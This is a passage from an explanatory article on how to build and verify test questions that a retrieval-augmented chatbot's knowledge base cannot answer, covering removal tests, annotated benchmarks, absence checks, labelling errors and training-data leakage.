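The team used all 257 of the Natural Questions items and a sample of 300 from HotpotQA.

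The last rule, which deals with repetition, removed 66% of the remaining Natural Questions items and 52% of those from HotpotQA. Without it, well over half of the supposedly unanswerable questions might have had answers a few results down the list. Some of those passages probably mention the right name without answering the question, so the true share is lower. A tester who deletes only the obvious source from a large knowledge base should expect a similar problem.

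The rule uses the original question as its search query, but an agent may phrase its queries quite differently, so the filter also hides any other passage that contains the answer or a known variant of it. This extra filter was needed in 27% of searches, and more often for Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to guess an answer and search for it. Chandradevan and colleagues then scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents had received with the source articles hidden, and found none that contained an answer.

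That scan looks for the same wording as the filter, so it can confirm that the filter worked but can't detect an implied answer. If a tester hid every handbook passage containing "£2,000", a passage saying that the insulation grant covers half of a £4,000 job would remain. Such leaks are probably rare in this test, because the remaining questions are about facts that few passages mention.

Matching by wording also limits which questions the test can include. The team excluded yes-or-no answers, years and plain numbers because they appear in too many unrelated passages. This rule would probably exclude a question about the size of a grant, although many of the questions people ask a benefits office are about amounts and dates. For a handbook of a few hundred pages, a person or a language model can read the remaining passages instead of relying on matching.

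Some removal tests don't separate the sources of a correct answer so carefully. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of its datasets. Systems still answered 16% to 18% of the questions correctly for HotpotQA and 3% to 4% for 2Wiki, another set of questions that need several facts. These answers may have come from the model's memory or from passages that remained in the knowledge base, and the count alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

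A tester can also remove material in stages. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), a study of industrial fault-finding, used three versions of its knowledge base, each with less information than the last, to obtain questions without a direct answer. This approach suits an organisation whose documents each cover one procedure, because removing a whole document leaves fewer fragments of the answer elsewhere.

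### Gaps that people find

Real knowledge bases have unintended gaps, some of which are found while the documents are being collected. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) collected one web page for each of 1,000 questions and found that 18 of the answers were missing. Such gaps are realistic because they arise from the ordinary work of building a knowledge base, but a tester can't choose how many there will be or what they will be about.

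People can also write questions and check which ones the documents don't answer. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) tested a chatbot built on the Portuguese government website gov.pt. The team started with 125 answerable questions, then added 12 from outside public services and 9 that fit the subject but have no answer on the site. Only those 9 are out-of-database questions, too few to measure an abstention rate precisely. If a system abstained on 6 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from about a third to nine-tenths.

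Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, worked on a larger scale. Professional annotators held conversations with a live retrieval-augmented system over one of four knowledge bases: Wikipedia articles, forum posts on personal finance, US government web pages, and technical documentation from a cloud provider. The smallest has about 50,000 passages and the largest about 183,000. At every turn, an annotator did the following:

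1. The annotator wrote a question that continued the conversation naturally.
2. The system retrieved passages and drafted a response.
3. The annotator checked the passages, searched for better ones and corrected the selection.
4. The annotator edited the response and labelled the question as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable.

Annotators then reviewed the 126 finished conversations, and 110 entered the test. They contain 842 test items, each consisting of a question and the conversation before it. Of these items, 777 are answerable or partially answerable, 10 are remarks such as "thank you", and 55, or about 7%, are unanswerable questions.

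That is a small yield for so much skilled work, and the team tried to automate the process by having a language model generate 200 more conversations over the same knowledge bases. But the documents often contained at least a partial answer to the questions the model wrote to be unanswerable.

A follow-up, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), added knowledge bases for banking and telecommunications and required annotators to include at least two unanswerable questions in every conversation. The team then took one question from each of 666 conversations, favouring the difficult kinds. Unanswerable and partially unanswerable questions make up 28% of this test, compared with 15% of the earlier one. The requirement makes the questions somewhat less realistic, because annotators who need two unanswerable questions will look for gaps in the knowledge base, whereas a real user, such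 as a tenant asking about a grant, just wants an answer.

Most of the models the team tested did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models held up better because they often replied that they didn't know. A public competition, SemEval-2026 Task 8, has also used the questions. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry that placed 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the parts that scored written responses, and attributes this mainly to having no specific method for unanswerable questions.

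Conversations add a difficulty because a question can depend on earlier turns. After four turns about the insulation grant, a tenant might ask "And how much for damp?" The chatbot has to work out that this refers to a different grant, and the earlier turns are full of figures that don't apply. In MTRAG-UN, nearly half of the questions in the retrieval test can't be understood without the earlier turns.

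In both tests, "unanswerable" means that the annotator found no relevant passage. One person with one search tool can miss a passage among 50,000, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be biased towards the retriever the annotators used. If that retriever ranks a relevant passage poorly, the annotator may label the question unanswerable, and a system with a better retriever then loses marks for answering it correctly.

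These questions also have no reference answer from an outside source. Both tests give full marks for "I don't know" on an unanswerable question and none for any other response, so a true answer from memory gets the same score as an invented one.

### Questions from user logs

An organisation that already runs a chatbot can take test questions from its logs. The housing agency could take the damp-repair question from its July logs, confirm that the March handbook doesn't cover it, and get the reference answer from the grants office. Logged questions should be the most realistic kind, because users wrote them for their own purposes and in their own words. The logs also show how often users ask about something the knowledge base doesn't cover, which questions written for a test can't show.

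The agency should draw a random sample from all queries and check each one against the documents, although this is slow if only a few in every hundred turn out to be unanswerable. Collecting only the queries that the chatbot declined would be quicker, but it would produce a biased test. It would miss the dangerous cases, where the chatbot confidently gave the £2,000 figure for the wrong grant, because the log records those as ordinary answers. It would also include some retrieval failures, where the handbook does contain the answer.

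Tenants also mention names, addresses and debts, so the agency would need to remove personal details before using the questions, and probably couldn't publish the questions. Logs are more useful for an organisation's own testing than for a public test. They can also guide the other methods. If a quarter of the gaps in the sample concern deadlines, a quarter of the removed facts should too.

### Choosing between removal and newer material

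The main advantage of removing a document is that the tester can ask the same question with and without it. If a chatbot gives the insulation grant amount when the passage is present and abstains when it is absent, the passage explains the difference, since nothing else has changed. With newer material, the answerable controls are different questions, which may be easier or harder than the unanswerable ones. The matched comparison requires running both versions, as Chandradevan and colleagues did. The PolicyBench results cover only the runs with the entry removed, so they can't show whether the conservative prompt also made GPT-4o refuse questions it had the facts to answer.

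The main disadvantage is that the removed facts are often old enough that the model could have learned them in training. With no context at all, GPT-4o gave an at least partly correct answer to 51% of the PolicyBench driving questions. Many of these questions, such as which control clears the windscreen in the rain, can be answered without the Singapore handbook. In the index-hole test, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly even with their evidence hidden. On DECLINECRAFT's newer questions, the best model scored 19.8% without retrieval, which Thakur and colleagues attribute to correct guesses based on older game rules. The two tests score answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a lower score on newer questions.

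The independence condition also fails if the model knows the answer from training, because P(Aᵢ | Fⱼ) is then high for every irrelevant fact Fⱼ, no matter how distinct the entries are. Removal therefore works best with private documents, such as internal procedures that no model has trained on.

Removed facts may also differ in kind from the facts that knowledge bases really lack. Someone once thought the £2,000 figure important enough to include, and the handbook still explains how to apply for that grant and who qualifies, whereas it contains nothing about the damp-repair grant. Deletion can leave other traces in the surrounding text too. Chandradevan and colleagues caution that outdated facts, false assumptions and private information may look different to a system from the gaps they made.

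A tester with newer documents can also create a matched pair by adding text instead of removing it. The agency could ask its chatbot the damp-repair question with only the March handbook in the knowledge base, then add the June announcement and ask again. The chatbot should abstain the first time and answer £1,200 the second. If the model's training data end before June, a correct second answer must come from the announcement or a lucky guess.

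## Checking that the knowledge base does not contain the answer

A question is out-of-database only if nothing in the knowledge base answers it. A failed search can't confirm this, because the search may have missed the answer. Few testers can read a whole knowledge base for every question, so they usually have a verifier read the chunks that a search returns. As a result, they mislabel some questions that the knowledge base does answer as out-of-database.

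*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests how language models reason from missing information. Its instructions allow a firm negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Evidence that is partial or sampled, or that covers a different period, supports only "unknown". The same rule applies to checking a knowledge base. Ten retrieved chunks are a sample, so not finding the answer in them doesn't establish that the knowledge base lacks it.

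By the same rule, a knowledge base can answer a question about something it never mentions. Suppose the March handbook lists every grant the agency offers, and the damp-repair grant isn't on the list. The handbook then shows that the answer to "Did the agency offer a damp-repair grant in March?" is no. It can't be used to answer the same question about July, because the list is complete only for March. A verifier that looks for passages about the damp-repair grant would find none and label both questions unanswerable, which is wrong for the March question.

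### The check in UAEval4RAG

Peng and colleagues describe a short check in the appendix to their paper, and Liu and colleagues later adapted it for CRUMQs. At this point a model has already written a question and its answer from a news article. The program then does the following:

1. It retrieves the six chunks of the knowledge base that are closest in meaning to the question.
2. A model answers the question from these six chunks.
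3. A model compares that answer with the one from the news. Its verdict is 1 if the answer is correct, and −1 if the answer is wrong or amounts to "I don't know".
4. The program discards the question if the verdict is 1 and adds it to the test if the verdict is −1.

For the damp-repair question, the six chunks would cover damp, repairs and the insulation grant. The model might reply "I don't know" or "£2,000". Neither matches £1,200, so the question is correctly included in the test.

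According to the paper's main text, the program instead verifies each retrieved chunk. In the appendix, the model gives one answer from all six chunks together, which can change the outcome. Suppose the knowledge base contains a February notice with the £1,200 figure, ranked fourth behind three chunks on the insulation grant. Given only the notice, the model would answer £1,200, and the program would discard the question. With the other chunks in the same prompt, the model might answer £2,000, and the question would enter the test with the wrong label.

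The comparison also treats every failure of the answering model as evidence that the answer is absent. A misread table, a figure from the wrong grant and an overcautious "I don't know" all produce a verdict of −1. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would pass every candidate question as unanswerable. A tester who uses a cheaper, weaker verifier will therefore get more questions and may mistake the larger number for success.

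### Four errors

The chunk with the answer may rank below sixth. DECLINECRAFT's default retriever left the intended chunk out of its top five for 9% of the answerable questions, and a check that looks at a similar number of chunks could miss a similar share. That figure is probably too low, because Thakur and colleagues kept an answerable question only if their verifier could find the answer in retrieved chunks, which removed some of the questions whose answers are hardest to find.

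The verifier may receive the right chunk and miss the answer. Thakur and colleagues give an example of a tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doing this. A player asked which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. The top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos, but the model replied that the context didn't contain the answer. If a verifier made the same mistake, an answerable question would enter the test as unanswerable.

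The knowledge base may hold an outdated answer, which UAEval4RAG counts as a mismatch, as in the Disney example described earlier. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024), a study of how models cope with imperfect retrieval, includes two real passages that disagree because one is older. One puts the membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, at 14 as of May 2017, and the other puts it at 15 as of June 2018. If a base held only the earlier passage and the news answer were 15, the check would classify the question as out-of-database. A system that replied "14, as of May 2017" would then lose marks for reporting its documents accurately. A similar mistake occurs if the model that wrote the question misread the news article, because the base may contain the true answer, which would not match the model's false one.

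Finally, the verifier may answer from memory. If its training data include the June announcement, it may reply "£1,200" even though none of the six chunks covers the damp-repair grant, and the program will discard a good question. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages supplied were insufficient. They attribute most of this to the models' existing knowledge and some of it to lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions. This error makes the test smaller but doesn't add wrong labels to it. The loss may not matter much, since a tested model could well answer the same questions from memory. Closed-book runs can reveal whether it does.

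UAEval4RAG has no published rate for any of these errors. The 92% figure from Peng and colleagues' review measures only how well requests fitted their categories. A reviewer would have to search the knowledge base to find missed answers, and the paper describes no such search.

### Asking whether the text is sufficient

Instead of comparing two answers, a verifier can judge whether the retrieved text supports any answer at all. Joren and colleagues define this formally. For a question Q and a context C, meaning the passages supplied with it,

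C is sufficient for Q ⇔ there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C

Here "plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. The definition doesn't mention a reference answer, so an incorrect or outdated answer in the text counts. If the agency raises the insulation grant to £2,500 and the handbook still gives £2,000, the handbook is sufficient for the question, so the question isn't out-of-database. The £2,000 figure isn't a plausible answer about the damp-repair grant, because the handbook gives it as the amount of the insulation grant.

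The definition also allows a verifier to combine stated facts, but not to add facts the text leaves out. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. It would if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. An ambiguous question counts as answerable only if the text resolves the ambiguity and answers the resulting question.

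To compare ways of applying the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and made the set deliberately difficult. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 62 contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, and that the methods made the following errors:

| Method | Uses the reference answer | Sufficient contexts missed, of 62 | Insufficient contexts accepted, of 53 |
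|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 8 | 7 |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to rate text | No | 4 | 10 |
| TRUE-NLI, a model that tests whether text implies a statement | Yes | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer's exact wording | Yes | 15 | 7 |

If a check for absence misses a context that is sufficient to answer a question, that question enters the test wrongly labelled as unanswerable. This is more serious than wrongly accepting a context as sufficient, which makes the tester discard a good question. Searching for the answer's wording misses almost a quarter of the sufficient contexts. Adding just one worked example to Gemini's prompt halved its misses. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the set is small, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact rates.

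Outdated answers need separate treatment because the sufficiency test removes them without recording why. A verifier with three labels would record whether the text gives the reference answer, a different answer, or no answer. Only the third group belongs in an out-of-database test. The second could form a separate test of how a system handles old information.

### Reading everything

If the knowledge base is small, the verifier can skip retrieval and read all the text. A tenants' handbook that is 80 pages long probably fits into a current model's prompt, so the verifier won't miss a chunk because retrieval ranked it too low. The verifier can still overlook something in a prompt that long.

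A tester can also feed the verifier one piece at a time. Joren and colleagues did this with FLAMe, which takes only short inputs. They cut each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and called it sufficient if any piece was. When a tester applies this method to a whole knowledge base, the verifier can't combine facts from different pieces, and false alarms accumulate. If it wrongly flags just one piece per thousand as containing an answer, a base of 200 pieces will trigger a false alarm for 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of the questions it really can't answer. The tester should therefore have a second verifier or a person check each flagged passage, which is quick because there is a specific passage to read.

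Some researchers keep the knowledge base small on purpose. *RECTIFY* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing and repairing retrieval-augmented systems, uses 30 short documents about ten fictional companies. Of its 100 questions, 84 have answers in the documents and 16 don't. Because the team wrote the documents, they know where the gaps are, and no model can have learned about the companies in training. They acknowledge that the collection is narrower than what real organisations use. A tester could still use a collection like this to measure a verifier's errors before relying on the verifier with a larger knowledge base.

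### Weaker and stronger searches

Park and Lee use a much lighter check. They retrieve five Wikipedia documents for each question and call the question unanswerable if none of the five contains the answer's wording. By this measure, between 24% and 35% of the questions in four public datasets are unanswerable. The label is reasonable for their aim, which was to test whether a model detects that the retrieved documents lack the answer. But it is very weak evidence that the rest of Wikipedia lacks the answer too. For many of these questions, the retriever probably missed an article that contains it.

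Matching the wording can also give wrong results within the five documents. A search for "£1,200" misses a passage that says "twelve hundred pounds" but matches an unrelated one that caps boiler repairs at £1,200. A tester might use a match to reject a candidate question quickly or to flag it for reading, but shouldn't treat the lack of a match as proof that the answer is missing.

Liu and colleagues retrieve ten chunks for each CRUMQs question and have a model judge whether the chunks answer it. The later quality ratings give a second check, because the model rates whether a question needs documents and whether they are sufficient, first with all the documents and then with only the knowledge base. The paper doesn't explain what a passing sufficiency score means in the second case, where the knowledge base is supposed to be insufficient. For partially unanswerable questions, it might mean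 that the knowledge base supplies some of the facts.

This check has two weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B both writes and verifies the questions, so it may repeat a misunderstanding when verifying them, although the team reviewed a subset by hand. The search also uses the whole question, which works poorly for questions with several parts. For example, a search for "Which pays more, the insulation grant or the damp-repair grant?" could fill all ten results with chunks on the insulation grant, even if another page gave the damp-repair amount. Searching separately for each required fact would be safer.

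Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that some labels are wrong or that the models had learned some of the answers in training. Three systems, built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and given access only to the knowledge base, matched the reference answer on 26% to 39% of the UAEval4RAG questions and 12% to 19% of the CRUMQs. Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers to what the models learned in training, but some could equally have come from chunks that the verifier never saw. They don't report a closed-book run, which would help to separate the two explanations. Testers looking for wrong labels should check the correctly answered questions first, because the supporting passage may be in the system's prompt.

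Thakur and colleagues' check for DECLINECRAFT is the most thorough of the four. It runs three searches of the older wiki pages for each unanswerable candidate, using the target fact, the question alone, and the question with its scenario. Each search combines keyword and embedding matches, reranks the results and returns ten chunks. The verifier then makes two decisions:

- Do the chunks found with the fact state it or directly imply it?
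- Do the chunks found with the question contain the information needed to give the expected answer?

The program removes the candidate if the answer to either is yes or if it can't interpret a reply. For copper horse armour, the search with the fact looks for text saying that the item gives 4 armour points. The search with the question alone leaves out the scenario about fences and jumping, which would otherwise fill the results with pages on horse riding.

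The verifier, Gemma 4 31B, is a different model from the question writer, and the team chose it for its strictness. In trials on draft answerable questions, it rejected 11 of 213 as unsupported by the wiki, while another candidate, Laguna S 2.1, rejected none of 144. Strictness helps with the answerable controls because the verifier is less likely to accept a question the wiki doesn't answer. But it also makes the verifier more likely to miss an answer that is there, which lets more mislabelled questions into the unanswerable set. A tester should therefore measure a verifier separately on both kinds of question. In an earlier build, three verifiers from different model families flagged 7.4% to 9.0% of 2,391 candidate facts as already present in the older pages. The similar shares are reassuring, though the models may have flagged different facts.

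| | Wording match | UAEval4RAG | CRUMQs | DECLINECRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text the check covers** | Five documents | Six chunks | Ten chunks | Up to 30 chunks |
| **What the search uses** | Question | Question | Question | Fact, question, and question with scenario |
| **Evidence of absence** | Answer's wording doesn't appear | Answer from the chunks differs from the news answer | Model judges that the chunks don't answer | Model finds neither the fact nor an answer |
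| **Verifier** | None | Language model | Same model as the writer | Different model from the writer |
| **Human search for missed answers** | None reported | None reported | Review of a subset | Review of all 300 questions |

### What deep searches still miss

A tester might hope to solve the ranking problem by retrieving hundreds of chunks. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, tested how far that helps. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and their method looks for relevant documents that a deployed system failed to retrieve. It begins with the system's answer and its ten retrieved documents, then repeats these steps up to three times:

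1. A model lists the topics that the answer and documents already cover.
2. It writes five new questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing. Each must contain a name, number or date from the original question or answer.
3. The system's own retriever fetches 50 documents for each new question.
4. A model keeps the documents that add a new topic or a new aspect of a known one.

The team tried this on public datasets whose creators had marked the relevant documents. They counted how many marked documents Re:CAP recovered that were missing from the top 500 results for the original question.

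| Dataset | Missing from the keyword top 500 | Missing from the keyword, embedding and combined top 500s |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| MuSiQue | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| TREC-COVID, biomedical papers | 48.0% | 21.2% |

These shares are out of the relevant documents that Re:CAP recovered, and Re:CAP misses some. The overall recall figures avoid this limitation because they are measured against the marked passages. On MuSiQue, the top 500 results held 77% of the marked passages with a combined keyword and embedding search, and 85% with a stronger embedding model. The two searches therefore missed 23% and 15% of the marked passages, even though each returned about one in 42 of the collection's roughly 21,000 paragraphs.

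MuSiQue is difficult because each question needs several facts, and the later facts may have little in common with the question. Suppose a tenant asks which number to call about damp in Elm Court. One handbook page places Elm Court in the northern district, and another gives the northern office's phone number without mentioning Elm Court or damp. The second page might rank very low for the original question, but a follow-up search for "northern district office" would find it at once. For a question with several parts, several searches with short result lists are likely to work better than one search with a long list.

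The TREC-COVID figure should be read more cautiously because each topic has about 493 relevant documents, so a search can miss many of them and still find an answer. However, the missed documents can still add information. Joshi and colleagues showed three annotators 123 documents from TREC-COVID and MuSiQue that were in none of the three top-500 lists. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 78.9% of these documents added something relevant that the system's original answer lacked.

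Re:CAP missed documents mainly because its search did not find them. On the datasets with questions that need a few specific documents, 95.3% of the documents it missed had never reached the judging model. A tester should probably pay for more varied searches before paying for a better judging model.

Re:CAP takes 250 to 500 model calls per question, which cost $0.59 to $2.05 in the experiments. Checking 1,000 candidates would cost roughly $600 to $2,000, although a version designed for this purpose could stop at the first passage that answers the question. Finding no such passage wouldn't prove that the collection lacks an answer, because badly chosen follow-up questions could produce the same result.

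### How labelling errors change a score

The following example uses invented figures. A tester has 1,000 candidate questions, and the knowledge base contains answers to 150 of them. The retriever finds the chunk containing the answer for 90% of those 150, and the verifier detects the answer in 95% of the chunks found. The verifier also wrongly drops 3% of the 850 questions whose answers are absent.

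| | Answer in the base | Answer absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 150 | 850 |
| **Dropped by the check** | 150 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 128 | 850 × 0.03 ≈ 26 |
| **Left in the test** | about 22 | about 824 |

The finished test has about 846 questions, of which 22, or 2.6%, are mislabelled. Now suppose a system abstains on 80% of the truly absent questions. On the mislabelled ones it usually finds the answer, so it abstains on only 5%. Its score is

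(0.80 × 824 + 0.05 × 22) / 846 ≈ 78.1%

The labelling errors lowered its score by about two points. Without any check, 15% of the labels would have been wrong and the score would have been 68.8%, so even an imperfect check is well worthwhile.

Better retrieval would again reduce mislabelling more than better judgement. A verifier that recognised every answer it received would cut the mislabelled share from 2.6% to 1.8%, while a retriever that found every answering chunk would cut it to 0.9%. Wrongly dropped questions have little effect on the labels. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* reports that its question validator, which checks more than whether the answer is absent, wrongly rejected 10% to 15% of good questions, far more than the invented rate of 3%. At 15%, the test would shrink to about 744 questions, but the mislabelled share would rise only to 2.9%. The greater risk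 is that the verifier drops the questions a tested system is most likely to answer wrongly, because both are most easily misled when the knowledge base contains something very similar to an answer.

An error of two percentage points can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second system abstains on 79% of the truly absent questions and, because its retriever is poor, on 60% of the mislabelled ones. It scores 78.5% and finishes ahead of the first system, although it is worse both at abstaining when the answer is absent and at finding the answer when it is present. Small differences between systems therefore mean little unless the tester knows that the share of mislabelled questions is smaller than those differences.

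The effect of mislabelled questions is harder to notice when the tested system uses the same retriever as the check. Of the 22 mislabelled questions, 15 were mislabelled because the retriever missed the chunk containing the answer, and the tested system will miss it too. If the system abstains on 80% of those 15, as it does when an answer is absent, it scores 79.4%, which is close to the correct 80%, but the test has counted 12 retrieval failures as correct abstentions. The check should search more deeply than the tested system does, preferably with a different retriever.

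### What a clean manual review proves

Thakur and colleagues reviewed all 300 of their unanswerable questions against the older wiki pages and found none that those pages answered. If a method produces mislabelled questions at a rate e, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent questions is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The review therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of questions, gives the same result.

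This holds only for errors the reviewer could have seen. Reviewers don't reread 2,642 pages for each question, so they depend on searches and their knowledge of the subject. If they notice only half of the mislabelled questions, the limit doubles to about 2%. In the invented test, where the true rate is 2.6%, a reviewer who noticed one error in five would have about a 21% chance of finding none in a sample of 300. A reviewer who reads the same ten chunks as the verifier can correct its judgement of them, but will also miss any answer that its search missed.

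A tester can estimate how often a reviewer finds answers that are in the base by mixing in control questions whose answers are known to be there. If the reviewer finds the answers to 45 of 50, the limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.1%. That estimate will be somewhat optimistic, because the mislabelled questions left in the test have already escaped one search and are harder to spot than typical controls. A trial by Joshi and colleagues was similarly easy. They removed marked passages from a system's initial results, and Re:CAP found at least 98% of them again, but those passages had originally ranked in the top ten.

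Reviewers will find more if they search in their own words, look in the sections where the answer should be, and check tables and lists, which chunking often separates from their headings. For the damp-repair grant, that means spending a few minutes reading the handbook's whole chapter on grants, where the figure would most likely appear.

### When to check the labels again

An absence label applies only to the version of the knowledge base it was checked against. When the agency adds its June announcement to the handbook, the damp-repair question becomes answerable, and a chatbot that replies "£1,200" is right. If the tester keeps the old label, the chatbot's score will fall even though it has improved. Joshi and colleagues note that organisations continuously add, edit and withdraw documents in large collections, so labels there can become outdated within days.

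Added and edited documents can supply a missing answer, so the tester should check every out-of-database question after either change. A quick first pass can compare the questions with the new text alone. But a new page may answer a question only in combination with an old one, for example by naming the northern district's office for the first time, so the tester should repeat the full search for questions on the same subject as the new text. Deleting a document can create an answer only by removing a contradiction, but it can also remove the answers to control questions. The tester should check those too, or the system will lose marks for abstaining correctly.

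Changing the retriever, embedding model or chunking method does not alter the documents' content, so the correct labels stay the same. The change may still reveal old labeling mistakes by finding passages that the first search missed. If a system starts correctly answering some questions labeled out-of-database after such a change, the tester should read the retrieved passages before concluding that the system has become less prone to abstain.

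For a knowledge base that changes every day, the practical solution is to test on a frozen copy and record the copy's date with each label. The agency could take a new copy each quarter, check the questions against it, and move those that have become answerable into the controls.

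## Keeping the model's memory from deciding the result

A system can easily answer some questions that pass the absence check because its model learned the answers in training. Its responses to these questions depend on the model's training data, so they show little about whether the system detects gaps in its knowledge base.

Liu and colleagues tested three systems with only the knowledge base, which gives an idea of how often this happens. On the UAEval4RAG questions, the system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 39% of the time, the one built on GPT-5 33%, and the one built on GPT-4o 26%. On CRUMQs, most of which need several facts, the systems were correct 12% to 19% of the time. The acceptable ratio, which is the share of responses that a judge considers appropriate for an unanswerable question, ranged from 28% to 67% on the UAEval4RAG questions and from 23% to 28% on CRUMQs.

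The Gemini system's score depends heavily on how a tester treats correct answers. It declined 51% of the UAEval4RAG questions and answered the other 49%, getting about four in five of those right, or 39% of all the questions. Its acceptable ratio was 48%. Dropping the questions it answered correctly would raise the ratio to 48 / (100 − 39), or about 79%, while accepting those answers would raise it to 48 + 39 = 87%. Both figures assume that the judge rated none of the correct answers acceptable, which seems likely, since abstentions alone could account for the 48%. On CRUMQs, dropping the correctly answered questions would leave every system at 35% or below.

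Needing several facts makes an answer harder to recall. If a model knows each of two facts independently with probability 0.39, it knows both with probability 0.39² ≈ 0.15, which is within the range for CRUMQs. But CRUMQs are also harder to answer in general. When Liu and colleagues supplied all the necessary documents, the best F1 score for answers was 31.9, compared with 84.4 on the earlier MultiHop-RAG set. The low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the models lacked the facts, because a model could know every fact and still get the question wrong.

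A system can also decline a question whose answer is in the model's memory. Two other GPT-4o systems in the same study, with different retrieval components, declined 94% of the UAEval4RAG questions and answered only 1% correctly, while the first GPT-4o system answered 26% correctly. The model's memory was the same in all three, so the number of correct answers in a retrieval test is a poor measure of what that memory contains.

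### Telling memory from a missed passage

In a closed-book run, the tester asks the same model the same questions with retrieval switched off. Comparing each pair of responses helps show whether a correct answer came from the model's memory or from a passage that the absence check missed.

| Without retrieval | With the knowledge base | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model remembers the answer |
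| Wrong, or abstains | Correct | The knowledge base contains the answer, or a related passage helped the model guess |
| Correct | Abstains | The model remembers the answer but keeps to its documents |
| Wrong, or abstains | Wrong | The model made up an answer or took it from a related passage |

Suppose the housing agency's chatbot correctly answers 40 of 200 out-of-database questions, and the model alone correctly answers 31 of those 40. The other 9 questions are the most likely to be mislabelled, so the tester should start by reading the passages the chatbot received for them. Some of the 31 could be mislabelled too, since an answer can be in both the handbook and the model's memory.

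Evaluators need to read the retrieved passages because retrieval can also improve a guess. For example, a model that guesses the rules for Minecraft's copper tools by analogy will do better if the retriever supplies the page on iron tools, even though that page never mentions copper.

The wording of the closed-book prompt also matters. Thakur and colleagues told models to refuse if their own knowledge didn't contain the answer. That suits an experiment on abstention, but it hides some of the answers a model could give. Without retrieval, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano attempted 57.5% of the unanswerable questions on average, while GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, attempted 97.7%. A tester who wants to find remembered answers should ask for a best guess.

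One run may not be enough to show whether a model remembers a fact. If a model recalls the fact in 60% of attempts, a single run misses it 40% of the time, while three runs all miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But repetition also gives lucky guesses more chances. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random is right at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. Requiring a minimum share of correct answers, as Sun and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

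### Using facts later than the cut-off

Questions written from newer documents are beyond a model's memory only if the documents postdate its training data, so the tester needs to know the training cut-off. Of the 27 models in the DECLINECRAFT study, 11 have no published cut-off, and all 11 came out after the wiki split of 31 March 2025. The other 16 have published cut-offs between December 2023 and January 2025. Thakur and colleagues caution that a model may know about things after its reported cut-off, so a tester would be wise to leave a margin of a few months.

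Newer models may also have been trained on the test's source pages. If the tester records the date of each page, they can easily select the questions whose pages postdate a given model's training cut-off. But the newest model then has the fewest questions, and models with different cut-offs are tested on different sets of questions.

This remedy fails if the system can search the web. A housing chatbot with web search can find the June announcement, so a reply of "£1,200" shows only that its search tool works. Some commercial systems may search by default, so the tester should switch web search off and check that it is off by asking about an event from the past week. If the agency wants to keep web search on for tenants, the test can still show whether the chatbot keeps to the handbook when told to, but not whether it recognises that it lacks the answer.

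### The leakage audit in DECLINECRAFT

Because the cut-offs are uncertain, Thakur and colleagues ran a leakage audit to look for signs that models had trained on the later wiki pages. They had every model respond to the 300 unanswerable questions without retrieval. Another model wrote reference answers from the later pages, and three judge models scored each response 1, 0.5 or 0. Abstentions and premise denials scored 0.

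Models can guess some answers from older game rules, and GPT-OSS 120B provides an estimate of how high a score guessing can produce. It can't have seen the later pages, because its cut-off is June 2024, about nine months before editors created the first of them. It still scored 19.8%, more than any other model, so a lower score is no sign of exposure. The team concluded there was no evidence that the models without a published cut-off had learned the pages.

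| Model family | Published cut-off | Attempted | Correct, all questions | Correct, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 97.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5 | May 2024 | 57.5% | 15.4% | 26.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | None | 87.2% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | None | 74.5% | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | 86.9% | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3 | None | 73.9% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-Next | None | 91.3% | 7.6% | 8.3% |

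One objection is that the overall score favours models that answer everything, since a model that declines a question has no chance of a lucky guess. Accuracy on attempted questions avoids this problem, and there the GPT-5 family leads GPT-OSS by 26.7% to 20.3%. Exposure can't explain the difference, because GPT-5's published cut-off is a month earlier than GPT-OSS's. The GPT-5 models probably declined the questions that were hardest to guess. Guessing can therefore exceed 20.3% on attempted questions, and a tester who treated any higher figure as a sign of exposure would have wrongly suspected GPT-5. The four families without a published cut-off score below both figures, which supports the team's conclusion.

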